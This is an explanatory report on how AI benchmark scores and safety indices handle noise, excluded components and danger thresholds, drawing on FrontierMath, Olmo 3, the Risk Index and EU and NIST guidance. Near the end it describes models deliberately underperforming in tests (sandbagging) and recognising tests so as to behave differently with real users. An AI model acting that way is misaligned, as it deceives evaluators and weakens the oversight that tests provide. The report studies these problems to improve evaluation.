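Epoch AI's revision of FrontierMath followed several of these safeguards. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It waited for a full human review before publishing new scores. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* shows that 12 of the 135 corrections and 7 of the 12 removals were in Tier 4, the hardest tier. The first version is still available.

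According to the company blog Digital Applied (2026), GPT-5.5 scored roughly 35% on the first version of Tier 4 and about 72.5% on the second.

Most of that rise must have come from the corrections. The first version had 48 private problems, so 35% is about 17 correct answers. The second has 41. If GPT-5.5 had failed all seven of the removed problems, removing them would have raised its score only to 17/41, or 41%. If it also went from failing to passing on all 12 corrected problems, it would score 29/41, or 71%. The revision can therefore explain nearly the whole rise, but only if the model had failed almost every faulty problem and then passed almost every corrected one. Luck or a change in test settings may also have contributed.

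Comparing scores across the two versions would be badly misleading. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives Fable 5 a score of 88% on the corrected Tier 4, against about 75% for GPT-5.5. If Fable 5's score were compared with GPT-5.5's score on the old version, its lead would look like 53 points instead of 13. The same mistake is easy to make on Tiers 1 to 3, where OpenAI's launch figure for GPT-5.5, from before the revision, was 51.7%, and Fable 5 has 87% on the corrected problems. According to Backlist, Epoch AI at first re-scored only a selection of notable models, so other models had scores only from the faulty version.

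## When should a whole noisy task be dropped from an index?

Dropping a noisy task makes an index more accurate only if the task's noise is larger than the difference between what it measures and what the other tasks measure. Developers have good evidence that dropping noisy tasks helps them choose between training methods. The case is weaker for risk indices, because safety tests tend to measure different things.

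### Filtering by signal-to-noise ratio

Training a large model on every candidate dataset is too expensive, so a developer can train a small model on each and pick the dataset whose small model scores best on a benchmark. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, studied which benchmarks make this method reliable. They measured success by decision accuracy, the share of dataset pairs that small and larger models rank in the same order.

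Their explanation rests on two quantities:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score, across models trained with similar computing power

noise = standard deviation of one model's last few checkpoints / mean score of those checkpoints

Suppose comparable models score between 40% and 50% on a benchmark, with a mean of 45%. Suppose also that the scores of one model's last checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, vary around 45% with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Dividing the 10-point range and the standard deviation by the mean gives a signal of 0.22 and noise of 0.02, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 11.

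Developers can use a model's checkpoints to measure noise without training more models. To test this method, Heineman and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their random starting values and ten that differed only in the order of the training data. Benchmarks with a lot of noise from these sources were also noisy between checkpoints.

Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well. Their ratio accounted for 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks.

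Heineman and colleagues then used the ratio to filter subtasks. They ranked MMLU's 57 subtasks, one for each subject, by signal-to-noise ratio and added them one at a time, starting with the highest. The top 16 together had a higher ratio than the full benchmark, and using only those improved decision accuracy by 2.6%. On AutoBencher, a benchmark written by AI, six subtasks were enough, and decision accuracy improved by 5%.

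A smaller test can have a better signal-to-noise ratio because some subtasks add noise without adding signal. Suppose the models' scores on one subtask span 10 points and the noise is 1 point. On a second subtask all the models are guessing, so there is no real spread and the noise is 2 points. The first subtask has a ratio of 10. The average of the two has a spread of 5 points and a noise of √(1² + 2²)/2, or about 1.1 points, so its ratio is about 4.5.

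There is weak evidence that noisy subtasks are also more likely to be faulty. An earlier audit found 20 MMLU subtasks in which at least 5% of the questions contained errors, and 10 of them were among the 20 subtasks with the lowest ratios. If errors and ratios were unrelated, about seven would fall in that group on average, and ten or more would do so about 8% of the time.

Filtering can also discard a good benchmark that has a bad scoring rule. Scoring the Minerva MATH problems by the share of exactly correct answers gave a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.9 and a decision accuracy of 51%, about the same as a coin toss. When Heineman and colleagues instead scored the same problems by how much probability the models gave to the correct answer's text, the ratio rose to 88.6 and decision accuracy to 90%. This method requires access to the model's probabilities, which outside testers often lack, and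 it doesn't suit long agent tasks.

### BoolQ and CruxEval

*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's technical report on a family of open models, describes how the institute applied this method. The team calculated ratios from the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier model and from ten outside models that used similar amounts of training compute. To reduce noise, it first switched from samples of 1,000 questions to the full sets.

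It removed BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models kept switching between mostly answering yes and mostly answering no. If 60% of the correct answers are yes, a model that always answers yes scores 60% and one that always answers no scores 40%, and neither score shows any understanding. Adding questions wouldn't reduce this noise, because the answers all shift together. Heineman and colleagues had also found little sampling noise on BoolQ but a lot of noise between checkpoints.

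CruxEval asks a model to predict what a piece of code will output, or which input would produce a given output. Dropping it was a harder decision because the report calls this a "relevant and unique capability". But the test's noise would have dominated the coding average, so the team removed CruxEval, and the average no longer covers that capability.

Leaving CruxEval out of the average is reasonable for a developer, who only needs the average to show whether a change in the training data helped with code in general. The team can still look at CruxEval separately. But if an index claimed to summarise coding ability for outsiders, dropping CruxEval would leave out part of that ability.

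Developing a model and scoring a released one also involve different kinds of noise. Variation between checkpoints matters when choosing a training dataset, because a small model's last checkpoint may have scored well by luck. It isn't an error in a released model's score, which measures one fixed checkpoint. A benchmark can therefore be too noisy for developing models but precise enough for judging released ones. Heineman and colleagues limit their conclusions to training noise and two kinds of prediction about larger models.

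### Components that reflect a trait and components that define a subject

In some indices, every component reflects the same underlying trait. If six benchmarks all measure general reasoning, the index builder can remove one and still measure reasoning with the other five. A component whose results conflict with the rest is suspect, because measures of the same trait should agree.

In other indices, the components define what the index measures. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. It adds up five signs, including heart rate and breathing, that need not be correlated. A hospital that dropped breathing because it correlated poorly with the other four would no longer be measuring the baby's condition.

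The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index looks much more like the Apgar score. A model can be overconfident on academic questions without being willing to help with virology, and vice versa. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies and uses the Center's tests as one of its sources, treats the tests' weak correlation with general capability as a strength. Otherwise, a company could appear to make progress on safety just by building a stronger model.

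Desai and colleagues provide the best evidence on how closely safety tests agree. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, and compared the resulting model rankings. Capability benchmarks for the same concept mostly produced similar rankings, but many correlations among safety benchmarks for refusal, bias or unsafe content detection were close to zero or negative.

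They also checked this with individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they compared a statistical model that gave each AI model one ability level with another that gave it a separate level for each benchmark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate levels improved prediction by 0.012 for capability benchmarks labeled with the same concept and by 0.032 for safety benchmarks labeled with the same concept. The safety benchmarks therefore had less in common than the capability benchmarks did.

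Refusal and over-refusal tests are an extreme case. Models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones too, so if both kinds of test are scored so that higher is better, they rank models in nearly opposite orders. If an index has four refusal tests and one over-refusal test, a filter that drops tests poorly correlated with the rest will remove the over-refusal test, the only one that penalises a model for refusing everything.

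Such a filter can also select for format. In a subset of benchmarks on reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues found that two benchmarks were more likely to agree if both used an AI model as the judge. Once they allowed for this, benchmarks that shared a concept were no more likely to agree. A multiple-choice test of refusal grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with the AI-judged refusal tests. In an index of mostly AI-judged tests, that test could look faulty even if the error came from the shared judge.

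Weak agreement doesn't prove that the components are sound. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, a popular test of social bias, tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks. Many BBQ questions don't give enough information to answer, and a model may choose a stereotyped answer because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. This is a reason to reconsider BBQ as a measure of bias, regardless of how noisy its scores are. Desai and colleagues also caution that safety concepts may have several real dimensions, in which case a good set of tests would produce low correlations.

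### The break-even point

If the components define what the index measures, the index should estimate the average of their true scores. Dropping a noisy component removes the random error it adds, but the index then estimates the average of the remaining components, which may be different.

The six-component example from earlier has five components with a standard error of 1 point and one with a standard error of 8. Let D be the divergence, meaning the distance between a model's true score on the noisy component and its average true score on the other five. The average of all six then differs from the average of the five by D/6. With all six components, the expected squared error of the index was 1.92. Without the noisy one, it is:

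(5 × 1²) / 25 + D² / 36 = 0.20 + D² / 36

Dropping the noisy component makes the index more accurate if D, the gap between the model's true score on that component and its average on the rest, is less than about 7.9 points. If D is larger, keeping the component is better. This break-even point is almost the same as the component's standard error of 8, so a simple rule is to consider dropping a component only if its standard error exceeds D.

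The rule allows much less noise when all the components reflect one trait. The index is then meant to measure that trait, so a component's divergence from it counts as error along with the component's noise. If the other five components each have a total error of 1 point, adding a sixth with equal weight makes the average less accurate if its total error exceeds about 1.5 points. It can therefore make sense to drop a noisy test from a reasoning index but keep the same test in a risk index.

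A shift common to all models doesn't affect rankings, just as a scaffold that helps every model equally doesn't. For rankings, D should therefore measure how much a model's gap between the component and the rest of the index differs from the average gap across models. For an index with a fixed danger threshold, D should measure the whole gap.

D has to be estimated, and noise inflates the estimate because the variance of the measured gaps across models is roughly D² plus the component's squared standard error. Dropping the component therefore helps when noise accounts for more than half of that variance. A builder who compares the standard error with the raw spread of the gaps will keep some components that should be dropped.

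### Leaving out one component at a time

Recalculating the index without a component shows directly how much that component matters. The Future of Life Institute published the Risk Index's component scores from May 2026, so the index can be recalculated for seven models with complete results. Lower scores are safer.

| Model | Risk Index |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 47.1 |
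| GLM-5.1 | 54.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.2 |
| Mistral Large | 69.3 |

The next table removes each component in turn. The last column gives the standard error above which dropping that component would make the index more accurate. This threshold comes from applying the keep-or-drop rule to the spread of the gaps between that component and the other five.

| Component left out | Safest model | Second | Lead (points) | Standard error above which dropping helps |
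|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 7.5 | – |
| Agent Red Teaming | Opus 4.7 | Grok 4.3 | 5.6 | 12.4 |
| Virology (refusal set) | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 0.6 | 16.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam – Miscalibration | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| MASK | Opus 4.7 | Grok 4.3 | 8.5 | 12.7 |
| Machiavelli | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 9.8 | 7.9 |
| TextQuests Harm | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 8.3 | 11.0 |

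Opus 4.7 ranks first in every version of the index, but almost all of its lead over GPT-5.5 comes from the virology test, where it scored 42.3 and GPT-5.5 scored 84.0. Removing that test would also make the seven models look 5.8 points safer on average. Which model ranks second depends on Agent Red Teaming, a test of resistance to jailbreaks, and MASK, a test of honesty.

The thresholds in the last column are high enough that most of these components would be worth keeping even with only 40 independent right-or-wrong questions, which give a standard error of at most 7.9 points. Humanity's Last Exam has the lowest threshold, 5.6 points, but its 2,500 questions should keep its standard error well below that. The thresholds are rough because they are estimated from only seven models. The true spread behind each one could be anywhere from about two thirds of the estimate to a little over twice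 the estimate.

A signal-to-noise filter might well remove Machiavelli, the test of deception in text-based scenarios, because six of the seven models scored between 52.0 and 56.6 on it, so it barely separates them. Removing it would widen most of the differences between models without changing their order. But it would also discard the evidence that these six models were about equally deceptive in the test, which is a limit of the rule.

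### How much freedom exclusion gives

Anyone who can choose which components to drop can often choose the winner. In the May 2026 data, removing two components is enough to put any of three models first:

| Components left out | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | **34.8** | 42.3 | 47.1 |
| Virology and Humanity's Last Exam | 34.6 | **32.0** | 49.0 |
| Agent Red Teaming and MASK | 36.8 | 50.6 | **36.0** |

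A builder could defend either exclusion after the fact, because Virology and Humanity's Last Exam both rely on specialist academic questions, and Agent Red Teaming and MASK both pressure the model to misbehave. There are 42 ways to average at least three of the six components, so a builder who tries them all can probably find a plausible reason for choosing one that gives the result they want.

The problem can arise without any intention to mislead. Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) introduced LilMoo, a small Hindi language model, in *Raising Bars, Not Parameters*. They began with ten Hindi benchmarks and dropped four because of high noise or a poor fit with training progress. One criterion was whether LilMoo's own score rose during training. The four they dropped included IITP-MR, a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, on which LilMoo's score tended to fall.

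IITP-MR may well have been a bad benchmark, since its scores also jumped around from one checkpoint to the next. But a model can get worse at something during training, and a rule that removes benchmarks with falling scores would hide the decline. The remaining benchmarks would favour the model the developer used to select them. Using several other models to choose the benchmarks would avoid this bias.

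Fatimah and colleagues also relied on judgement when choosing which benchmarks to keep. They kept Global PIQA, a test of physical common sense, because its scores rose overall, even though it was one of the two most volatile benchmarks. They also kept MMLU, although LilMoo never scored as much as five points above chance on it. Unlike *Signal and Noise*, they defined the signal-to-noise ratio as the mean score divided by its standard deviation. A model that scores steadily at chance can therefore have an excellent ratio, better than that of a model that improves a lot.

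### Dropping a component for one model

A missing score can remove a component from one model's average but leave it in the others'. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Max had no Agent Red Teaming score in the May 2026 data, so its published average of 56.3 covers only five components. With that average, it appears to rank ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro (57.7) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (60.2).

On the five tests that all three models took, Qwen does worst, averaging 56.3 against 55.6 for Gemini and 54.1 for DeepSeek (higher scores are worse). It ranks better on the published averages because it has no score for Agent Red Teaming, a test on which most models do badly. If Qwen had scored 71.7 on that test, the average for the other seven models, its index would have been 58.9.

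The Future of Life Institute's table of results from HELM Safety, a set of five safety tests from Stanford University, contains a similar case. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a score of 0.00 on BBQ. BBQ's questions offer three options, so guessing should give about a third, and the most likely explanation is that the grader couldn't read Gemini's answers. Gemini's overall score of 0.87 matches the average of its other four tests, which suggests that someone left BBQ out. Including the zero would lower the overall score to 0.70.

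Leaving out a broken result is sensible, but the same rule should apply to every model. Mistral Large also scored far below guessing on BBQ, at 0.14, but its overall score of 0.67 includes that result. Without BBQ, its overall score would be about 0.81. The table doesn't explain the difference in treatment.

### Alternatives to dropping

Keeping a component and dropping it are the two extremes, and an option between them is usually better. The table shows how much squared error each option adds to the six-component index for the earlier component with a standard error of 8 points, assuming that models' true scores on it typically differ from the rest by 6 points. It ignores the small errors in the other five components.

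| Option | Calculation | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Keep at full weight | 8² / 36 | 1.78 |
| Drop | 6² / 36 | 1.00 |
| Run each question ten times | 0.4 × 8² / 36 | 0.71 |
| Halve the weight | (8² + 6²) / 144 | 0.69 |
| Shrink | (8² × 6²) / (8² + 6²) / 36 | 0.64 |
| Use four times as many questions | 4² / 36 | 0.44 |
| Use four times as many questions, then shrink | (4² × 6²) / (4² + 6²) / 36 | 0.31 |

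Dropping the component is better than keeping it at full weight, as the rule predicts, but every other option is better than dropping it. The figure for ten runs assumes that answers vary as in Miller's example, where ten runs leave 40% of the variance.

Shrinkage, as in partial pooling, gives the component's own score a weight of 6²/(6² + 8²), or 36%, and gives the remaining weight to the score predicted from the model's other results. If a model averages 50 on the other five components, and models usually score 10 points higher on this one, its predicted score is 60. If it actually scores 80, its shrunken score is 60 + 0.36 × (80 − 60), or 67.2.

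For rankings, this shrinkage is equivalent to cutting the component's weight in the index from 16.7% to 6%. The formula gives the best weight, but halving the weight does almost as well, which helps because the typical divergence is never known exactly.

Shrinking and dropping a component can both be badly wrong about an unusual model, as can partial pooling in general. If a model's true divergence is 20 points instead of 6, keeping the component at full weight still adds 1.78 to the squared error, while shrinking it adds 4.8 and dropping it adds 11.1. An index builder who expects a few extreme models should shrink less than the formula suggests, or also show the unadjusted score.

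Separate reporting works differently because it changes the index's stated scope. If the builder removes virology, calls the result an index of the other five behaviours, and prints the virology score beside it with its interval, the divergence is no longer an error. This is the best option when the noisy component is the only one on its subject and the builder lacks the resources to measure it better. It fails if readers still treat the five-component figure as the overall risk, which is likely if the index keeps the same name.

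### A procedure for excluding components

The order of the steps matters because evaluators get most of their freedom to choose a winner from setting the exclusion rule after they see the scores.

1. Before looking at any scores, write down what the index should cover and whether its components reflect one trait or define a subject.
2. Set the rule for reviewing a component in advance. For a subject with several parts, it could be that noise makes up more than half of the variance in the gaps, estimated from models whose developers have no say in the decision.
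3. Look for a cause that can be repaired, such as a grader that misreads answers or a scoring rule that discards partial success. Then add questions or runs if they are affordable.
4. If the component is still too noisy and others measure the same trait, drop it or give it less weight. If nothing else covers its subject, shrink it or report it separately and change the description of the index.
5. Apply the decision to every model, including earlier ones, and compare models only on components that they all completed.
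6. Publish the reasons, the score on each excluded component and the ranking with each component left out in turn.

Desai and colleagues come close to this standard in their exclusions. They removed four benchmarks because the best model was barely ahead of the median, using a stated cut-off of 0.05 on a normalised scale. They removed another four because answer formatting had made the benchmarks' rankings disagree with earlier results for the same models. Neither reason depended on whether a benchmark agreed with the others in its group, which was the question they were studying.

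The Olmo 3 team explained why it removed BoolQ and CruxEval, and it set aside four benchmarks that it didn't use during development. Scores on those four can show whether improvements on the filtered average carry over to tests that didn't influence the decisions.

The Risk Index's May 2026 scores cover the same six tests that the Center for AI Safety listed when it launched the index in late 2025. A stable list leaves less room to choose a winner by changing the tests. It also makes Opus 4.5's launch score of 33.6 roughly comparable with Opus 4.7's 34.8, if the tests themselves did not change. The fifth step still fails because the Qwen result is missing.

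The Future of Life Institute changed the components of its index in the summer 2026 edition, keeping 35 indicators from the previous edition and adding two, on major safety incidents and on military use of AI. It said it wanted to track real-world harm and high-stakes uses more fully. Both additions are in Current Harms, one of six groups of indicators that count equally towards a company's overall grade.

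In the same edition, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. The new indicators could explain at most two of those three places. xAI received an F for Current Harms. With its other five grades unchanged, a D+ or slightly better there would have been enough for fifth place, but it would have needed roughly an A to catch Meta in fourth. Outsiders can't check whether the new indicators did lower xAI's rank, because the expert reviewers grade each group of indicators as a whole and the Institute didn't publish a ranking based on the original 35.

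## Should the rule change when the index is used to judge danger?

The rule should change because overestimates and underestimates are no longer equally harmful. The keep-or-drop rule treats an index that is five points too high as equally bad as one that is five points too low, which is reasonable for a ranking. But if a developer uses the index to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, an underestimate may put a dangerous model on sale, while an overestimate may only delay a harmless one. A noisy component is then worth keeping if it improves the decision, given the harm each mistake would cause.

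### The probability at which to act

Suppose a developer has to decide whether to hold back a model that may be able to help with a serious attack. Let p be the probability that it can. Let F be the cost of holding back a harmless model (a false alarm) and M the cost of releasing a dangerous one (a miss). Holding the model back has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and releasing it has an expected cost of p × M. The developer should hold it back if releasing it would cost more:

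p × M > (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when the probability of danger is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

M includes only the harm that holding the model back would prevent. If attackers can already get the same help from another model, M is smaller and the developer needs a higher probability before acting.

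The cost ratio also sets a confidence level. A one-sided upper bound puts all the permitted error on one side, so there is a 10% probability that the true value lies above a 90% bound. Acting at a probability of 10% therefore means acting whenever the 90% upper bound is above the danger threshold. The table applies this to a threshold of 50% on a set of hazardous tasks, using the Beta–Bernoulli method:

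| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Act above a probability of | Passes that trigger action, out of 10 | Out of 40 | Out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 6 | 21 | 201 |
| 9 times | 10% | 3 | 16 | 188 |
| 99 times | 1% | 2 | 13 | 177 |
| 999 times | 0.1% | 1 | 11 | 170 |

Using ordinary error bars also implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A developer who acts whenever the top of a 95% interval is above the threshold is acting once there is a 2.5% probability that the true value is above it, which is right if a miss is 39 times as bad as a false alarm. With bars of one standard error, which Stats for Evals describes as very common in AI labs' charts, that probability is about 16%, which is right if a miss is only about five times as bad.

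### Unknown costs and too many alarms

One objection is that nobody knows these costs, least of all for a kind of attack that has never happened. Another is that a cautious rule produces many false alarms. Of the models with a 10% probability of being dangerous, nine in ten are harmless. Staff who repeatedly see harmless models held back may start overriding the rule, including for a dangerous model.

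Leaving unstated how bad each kind of error is doesn't avoid the first problem, because any trigger implies some ratio between them. The trigger also isn't very sensitive to the exact ratio. With 40 tasks, raising the ratio from 9 to 999 lowers the trigger only from 16 passes to 11, so two people who chose those ratios would still agree about a model that passes 5 tasks or 20.

The number of false alarms depends on the size of the test as well as on how cautious the rule is. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a harmless model that can pass 20% of tasks like these will trigger action 32% of the time on a ten-task test, but only 0.3% of the time on a 40-task test.

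The first response to an alarm can also be limited to more testing. Suppose missing a danger causes a loss of 900 units, delaying a safe model causes a loss of 100, and another round of tests causes a loss of 5. Delaying the release is worthwhile if the probability of danger is above 10%, and more testing is worthwhile above about 0.6%, provided the tests would reliably catch the danger. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum's guide to industry practice, similarly notes that developers may prefer to send too many models for further assessment, since missing a harmful capability has worse consequences than extra testing.

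Loss of trust is still a harm, and F should include it. If it makes each false alarm three times as harmful, the threshold rises from 10% to 25%.

### Failing to detect a capability and ruling it out

Suppose the danger threshold is a 50% success rate and a model passes two tasks out of ten. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 6% to 51%, so the test hasn't shown that the model is dangerous, but it hasn't ruled that out either. A developer could truthfully report that the score was "not significantly above the threshold", but it could report the same if the model had passed eight tasks.

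The next table shows which scores settle the question at the 95% level:

| Tasks | Passes that rule out a 50% success rate | Passes that leave it open | Passes that confirm a rate above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0–1 | 2–8 | 9–10 |
| 40 | 0–13 | 14–26 | 27–40 |
| 400 | 0–180 | 181–219 | 220–400 |

A capability that test results don't rule out may still be unlikely. After two passes out of ten, the Beta–Bernoulli method gives a 3.3% probability that the true success rate is above 50%. That probability justifies action only if a miss would be more than about 30 times as harmful as a false alarm. With only ten tasks, the 3.3% estimate also depends heavily on the method's prior.

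Thresholds of this kind appear in safety frameworks, the documents in which developers say what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer, gives an example for cyberattacks, which a model reaches when it can solve, "with 50% reliability", hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The developer would then have to protect the model's weights against most thieves and check the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities. The burden of a false alarm includes taking these measures unnecessarily.

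The definition sets a success rate but not the number of tasks to measure it on. The UK AI Security Institute's set had only six tasks of eight hours or more. Evaluators could rule out a 50% success rate only if a model failed all six, because one pass leaves an interval that extends to 56%.

### Tests with no failures

Tests of safeguards raise the same problem from the other side, because the developer wants to show that failures are rare. Suppose a model refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test. If each request had an independent probability p of getting past the safeguards, the chance of seeing no failures in n requests would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

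(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 requests with no failures, or 473 with one. A bound of 0.1% would take about 3,000 requests without a failure.

A one-sided bound makes sense here because nobody needs protection against a failure rate that is lower than expected. It is also somewhat tighter. For 100 refusals out of 100, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3.0%, compared with 3.7% from the Wilson interval.

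The bound depends heavily on the requests being independent. If the 300 requests are 30 requests with ten wordings each, and the wording doesn't affect the outcome, the bound rises from 1.0% to 9.5%.

Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. And a real attacker will look for the requests that work best, while the bound applies only to requests like those in the test.

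### Keeping a noisy test of a severe hazard

A noisy test may be the only evidence about a severe hazard, which is a strong reason to keep it. But if crossing a threshold on that test automatically leads to action, noise can trigger the action or prevent it.

Suppose a short biology test flags 80% of dangerous models and, by mistake, 30% of harmless ones. A false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 9. The total cost per 100 models depends on how many of them are dangerous:

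| Policy | 15 in 100 are dangerous | 2 in 100 are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back every model | 85 | 98 |
| Release every model | 135 | 18 |
| Hold back the models that the test flags | 52.5 | 33 |

If 15 models in 100 are dangerous, the test is well worth using despite its noise. Without it, the policy with the lowest loss is to hold back every model, which gives a loss of 85 instead of 52.5.

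If only 2 in 100 models are dangerous, acting on every flag is worse than ignoring the test, because a flagged model has only about a 5% probability of being dangerous, below the 10% needed for action. The flag still raises that probability from 2%, so a developer could combine it with other evidence or use it to justify more tests. If a miss were 20 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of nine times, acting on the flag alone would be worthwhile.

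Noise in one component can put a model on the wrong side of an index's danger threshold. Suppose an index averages six equally weighted components and has a danger threshold of 50. Five components average 52, and the sixth, on biology, has a standard error of 8 points. The index crosses the threshold if the measured biology score is above 40. A model with a true biology score of 50 belongs above the threshold but has an 11% chance of being placed below it. A model with a true biology score of 30 belongs below the threshold and has the same chance of being placed above it.

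Dropping biology would leave the index at 52 in both cases, which prevents the first mistake but guarantees the second. It would also hide the hazard completely if biology were the only component with a high score.

Noise alone is therefore a poor reason to exclude the only test of a severe hazard from an index of danger, unless the test is so unreliable that no result could change the decision.

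### Averages, worst cases and separate domains

An average can hide a dangerous score in one domain. Acting on the highest score instead makes false alarms more common, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

The table compares these approaches for two models across six domains, each with a danger threshold of 50 and a standard error of 8 points. The first model has a true score of 40 in every domain. The second has 80 in one domain and 40 in the other five.

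| Rule for acting | Chance of acting on the first model | Chance of acting on the second model |
|---|---|---|
| The average is above 50 | 0.1% | 15% |
| Any domain is above 50 | 49% | Nearly 100% |
| Any domain is above 50, and again on new tasks | 7% | Nearly 100% |

Using the average almost never produces a false alarm, but it usually fails to flag the second model. Using the worst domain flags that model, but it also wrongly flags the first one about half the time. Retesting the flagged domain removes most of these false alarms.

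Requiring a second test to confirm a score above 50 also raises the chance of missing a domain whose true score is above 50. A domain with a true score of 55 would exceed 50 on a single test 73% of the time, but on two tests in a row only 54% of the time. A developer can reduce this risk by applying temporary safeguards until the second result is in and by pooling the two results when they disagree.

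The worst case for a dangerous capability is the model's best performance, while for a safeguard it is the worst failure. A safeguard score that counts all failures equally can hide differences in their severity. Researchers at Princeton University contrast an AI agent that returns results in the wrong format with one that deletes a production database, and recommend that testers report the worst outcomes and the distribution of severity alongside the average.

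Reporting each domain with its own interval and threshold avoids much of the conflict. An average can still summarise the results, but it shouldn't be the basis for deciding whether a model is safe.

### Underperformance in tests

All these bounds assume that the test shows what the model can do. The score will be biased downwards if the tester uses a poor prompt, supplies too few tools or stops the model too early. The same is true if the model underperforms deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

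Suppose a model can solve half of a set of hazardous tasks, but the test brings out only 70% of its successes, so its expected score is 35%. With 14 passes out of 40, the Wilson interval runs from 22% to 50.5%, which just includes the true rate of 50%. With 140 passes out of 400, the interval narrows to between 30% and 40% and appears to rule out the true rate.

If the tester knew that the test captured 70% of the successes, dividing the limits by 0.7 would give a corrected interval of 44% to 57%. In practice, the tester can only estimate that share from experiments with better prompts, more computing power or further training. Those experiments may still miss deliberate underperformance.

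Checking for signs that a model knows it is being tested helps only partly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that test AI, warns in its guide *Best Practice* (2026) that a model may recognise a test without saying so. If a model refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test because it recognises the test, the 1% bound doesn't apply to its behaviour with real users.

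### What developers report

Developers publish test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and several of these cards compare a model with human experts. The Frontier Model Forum cites OpenAI's card for its deep research system, where medical professionals were the baseline for solving problems in virology experiments, and Anthropic's card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which compared the model's knowledge of biological weapons with several levels of human expertise.

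A human baseline has a standard error too. Suppose experts average 40% with a standard error of 5 points, and a model scores 30% with a standard error of 4 points. If the tester treats the expert score as exact, the model is 2.5 standard errors below it, which seems to rule out expert-level performance. Including both errors reduces the gap to 1.6 standard errors, which is slightly too small to rule out expert-level performance with a one-sided 95% bound.

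Developers also differ in how they try to get the best performance from a model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' approaches. It notes that Anthropic used flexible text limits in its cyber tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reported some results from its tests on weapons of mass destruction as "pass@5", meaning success in at least one of five attempts. If a model has an independent 20% chance of success on each attempt, its pass@5 rate is 67%. The pass@5 rate is more relevant if an attacker can try five times and recognise a good answer, but it can't be compared with a threshold set for single attempts.

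The Frontier Model Forum's guidance treats intervals as optional, stating that results "may include error margins or confidence intervals". It is firmer that developers should interpret negative results from realistic attack simulations cautiously, because a larger sample might reveal a capability hidden by noise. It also recommends allowing for better prompts and tools that appear after release.

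### What public bodies require

The most detailed official text is the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies can choose to sign the Code as a way of showing that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Four of its provisions deal with uncertainty or underperformance:

- Tests must have "high scientific and technical rigour". The glossary says developers may show part of this through "large enough sample sizes" and by "measuring statistical significance and statistical power".
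- Decisions about acceptable risk must include a safety margin that allows for "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties", including the possibility that tests understated a model's capabilities. Developers have to report the margins they used.
- Tests must minimise the risk of sandbagging and match the effort that relevant attackers could put into getting results from the model.
- Developers must assess each identified risk separately as well as judging the overall risk, so a low average can't excuse a high score in one domain.

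None of these provisions sets a confidence level, a minimum number of questions or a size for the safety margin. Two companies could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same result of two passes out of ten, and both could argue they had followed the Code.

The Code also exempts a model from some requirements if it is similar to one the developer has already found safe. Among other conditions, the new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the older model's, "within a negligible margin of error". If a developer used the benchmark's own error as the permitted margin, a noisier benchmark would make the exemption easier to get. The Code guards against this by also requiring a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error.

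A sound way to apply that margin is to check the upper bound on the gap between the two models. Suppose they get the same score on 40 questions, with one answer to each. Under the assumptions from Miller's sample-size calculation, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the new model's lead is 17 points. With 198 questions and ten answers to each, it is 4 points. A developer would need the larger test to show that any increase was small.

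In the United States, the main guidance is a voluntary draft, NIST AI 800-2. NIST released it in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). According to the Princeton researchers, the draft covers statistical analysis and warns that an analysis may omit variation from prompts and test conditions. It also says that high-stakes assessments "may focus on best- or worst-case behavior", which allows worst-case reporting without requiring it.

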